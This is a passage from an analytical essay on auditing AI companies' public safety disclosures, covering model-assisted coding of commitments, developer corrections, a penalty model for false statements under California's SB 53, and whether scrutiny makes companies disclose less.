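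Running a model several times doesn't necessarily make its coding more reliable. In Zhu's study, the model's three runs agreed closely about whether developers had announced their changes (a score of 0.86), but agreed less well with the codes Zhu had already reviewed (about 0.70). Zhu then re-examined those codes and changed 125 of them, after which agreement with the three runs rose to about 0.85. Without a second human coder, nobody can tell whether the changes corrected real mistakes or whether the model's answers had swayed Zhu towards the same interpretations.

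The simplest safeguard is for a person to read the original text behind every claim that could become an accusation. That is quick for a single launch but slow for hundreds of commitments. Letting developers point out errors also helps. Zhu keeps a public list of corrections and promises to fix any code that a developer shows to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. But a developer has little reason to report a mistake in its favor, so corrections will tend to make developers look better, even if each one is accurate.

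### Does checking teach companies to say less?

It probably does in some cases, although nobody has measured the effect. The effect may depend on whether critics object to missing information or to something the company disclosed. Google published the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card within weeks of the criticism, and xAI published its Grok 4 model card the month after Fortune reported that it was missing. The criticism may not have prompted either company to publish, but complaints about a missing document at least give a company a reason to publish one.

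Complaints about what a document contains can lead developers to publish less. About nine months after the press reported that xAI had exceeded its own limit on dishonesty, the company removed the limit from its policy. It changed much else at the same time and gave no reasons, so the timing only suggests a connection. But another company's lawyers could easily conclude that xAI should not have published a numerical limit.

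Penalties for false statements raise a similar problem. Suppose a company can lie, speak honestly or stay silent, and silence brings no gain or cost. A lie gains it *G*, and it gets caught with probability *r*. Honest disclosure is worth *T*, but with probability *e* the company makes an innocent mistake and gets punished anyway. If the penalty is *F*, lying doesn't pay when r × F is greater than G, and honest disclosure still pays when e × F is less than T. The penalty deters lying without deterring honesty if:

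G / r < F < T / e

Suppose a lie is worth $300,000 to a company and the company gets caught half the time. The penalty must then be more than $600,000 to deter lying. If honest disclosure is worth $50,000 and 2% of honest statements lead to punishment, the penalty must also be less than $2.5 million to avoid deterring disclosure. With these hypothetical figures, the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 would work well because it falls between the two limits.

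If 10% of honest statements led to punishment, the upper limit would fall to $500,000, which is below the lower limit. No penalty could then deter lying without also deterring honest disclosure, and with a $1 million penalty the company would do best to say nothing. SB 53's good-faith exception is useful because it keeps *e* low. If a lie was worth $10 million to a company because it helped launch a product early, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. SB 53's maximum penalty would then do little to deter lying by itself, though the company might still fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

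The calculation assumes that silence carries no penalty, which isn't true for every subject. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so saying nothing about those would break the law. But the law doesn't require developers to let engineers give interviews, and an engineer's careless remark about compliance could get the company into trouble. A cautious company might therefore publish the required summary in vague language and discourage its staff from speaking publicly.

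The public would be no worse off without some of this speech. When the Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its weapons scanners, buyers lost some advertising that could have misled them. A safety assurance that companies would give whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so readers learn nothing from it and would lose nothing if it disappeared. Specific figures, dates and admissions of failure would be a real loss.

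Investigators can encourage candour by judging companies less harshly for problems they report themselves than for problems others find. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that promptly report their own breaches. The reduction would have to apply only to the reported breach, because otherwise a company could report a minor breach and ask for leniency on everything else.

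To test whether companies are learning to say less, a researcher could compare launch posts from before and after the April 2026 dispute over Mythos Preview, counting how often they mention how long customers had used the model before release. A sharp fall would suggest that companies had started editing their testimonials, but they might instead have stopped giving customers early access. The researcher would need to ask the customers which it was.
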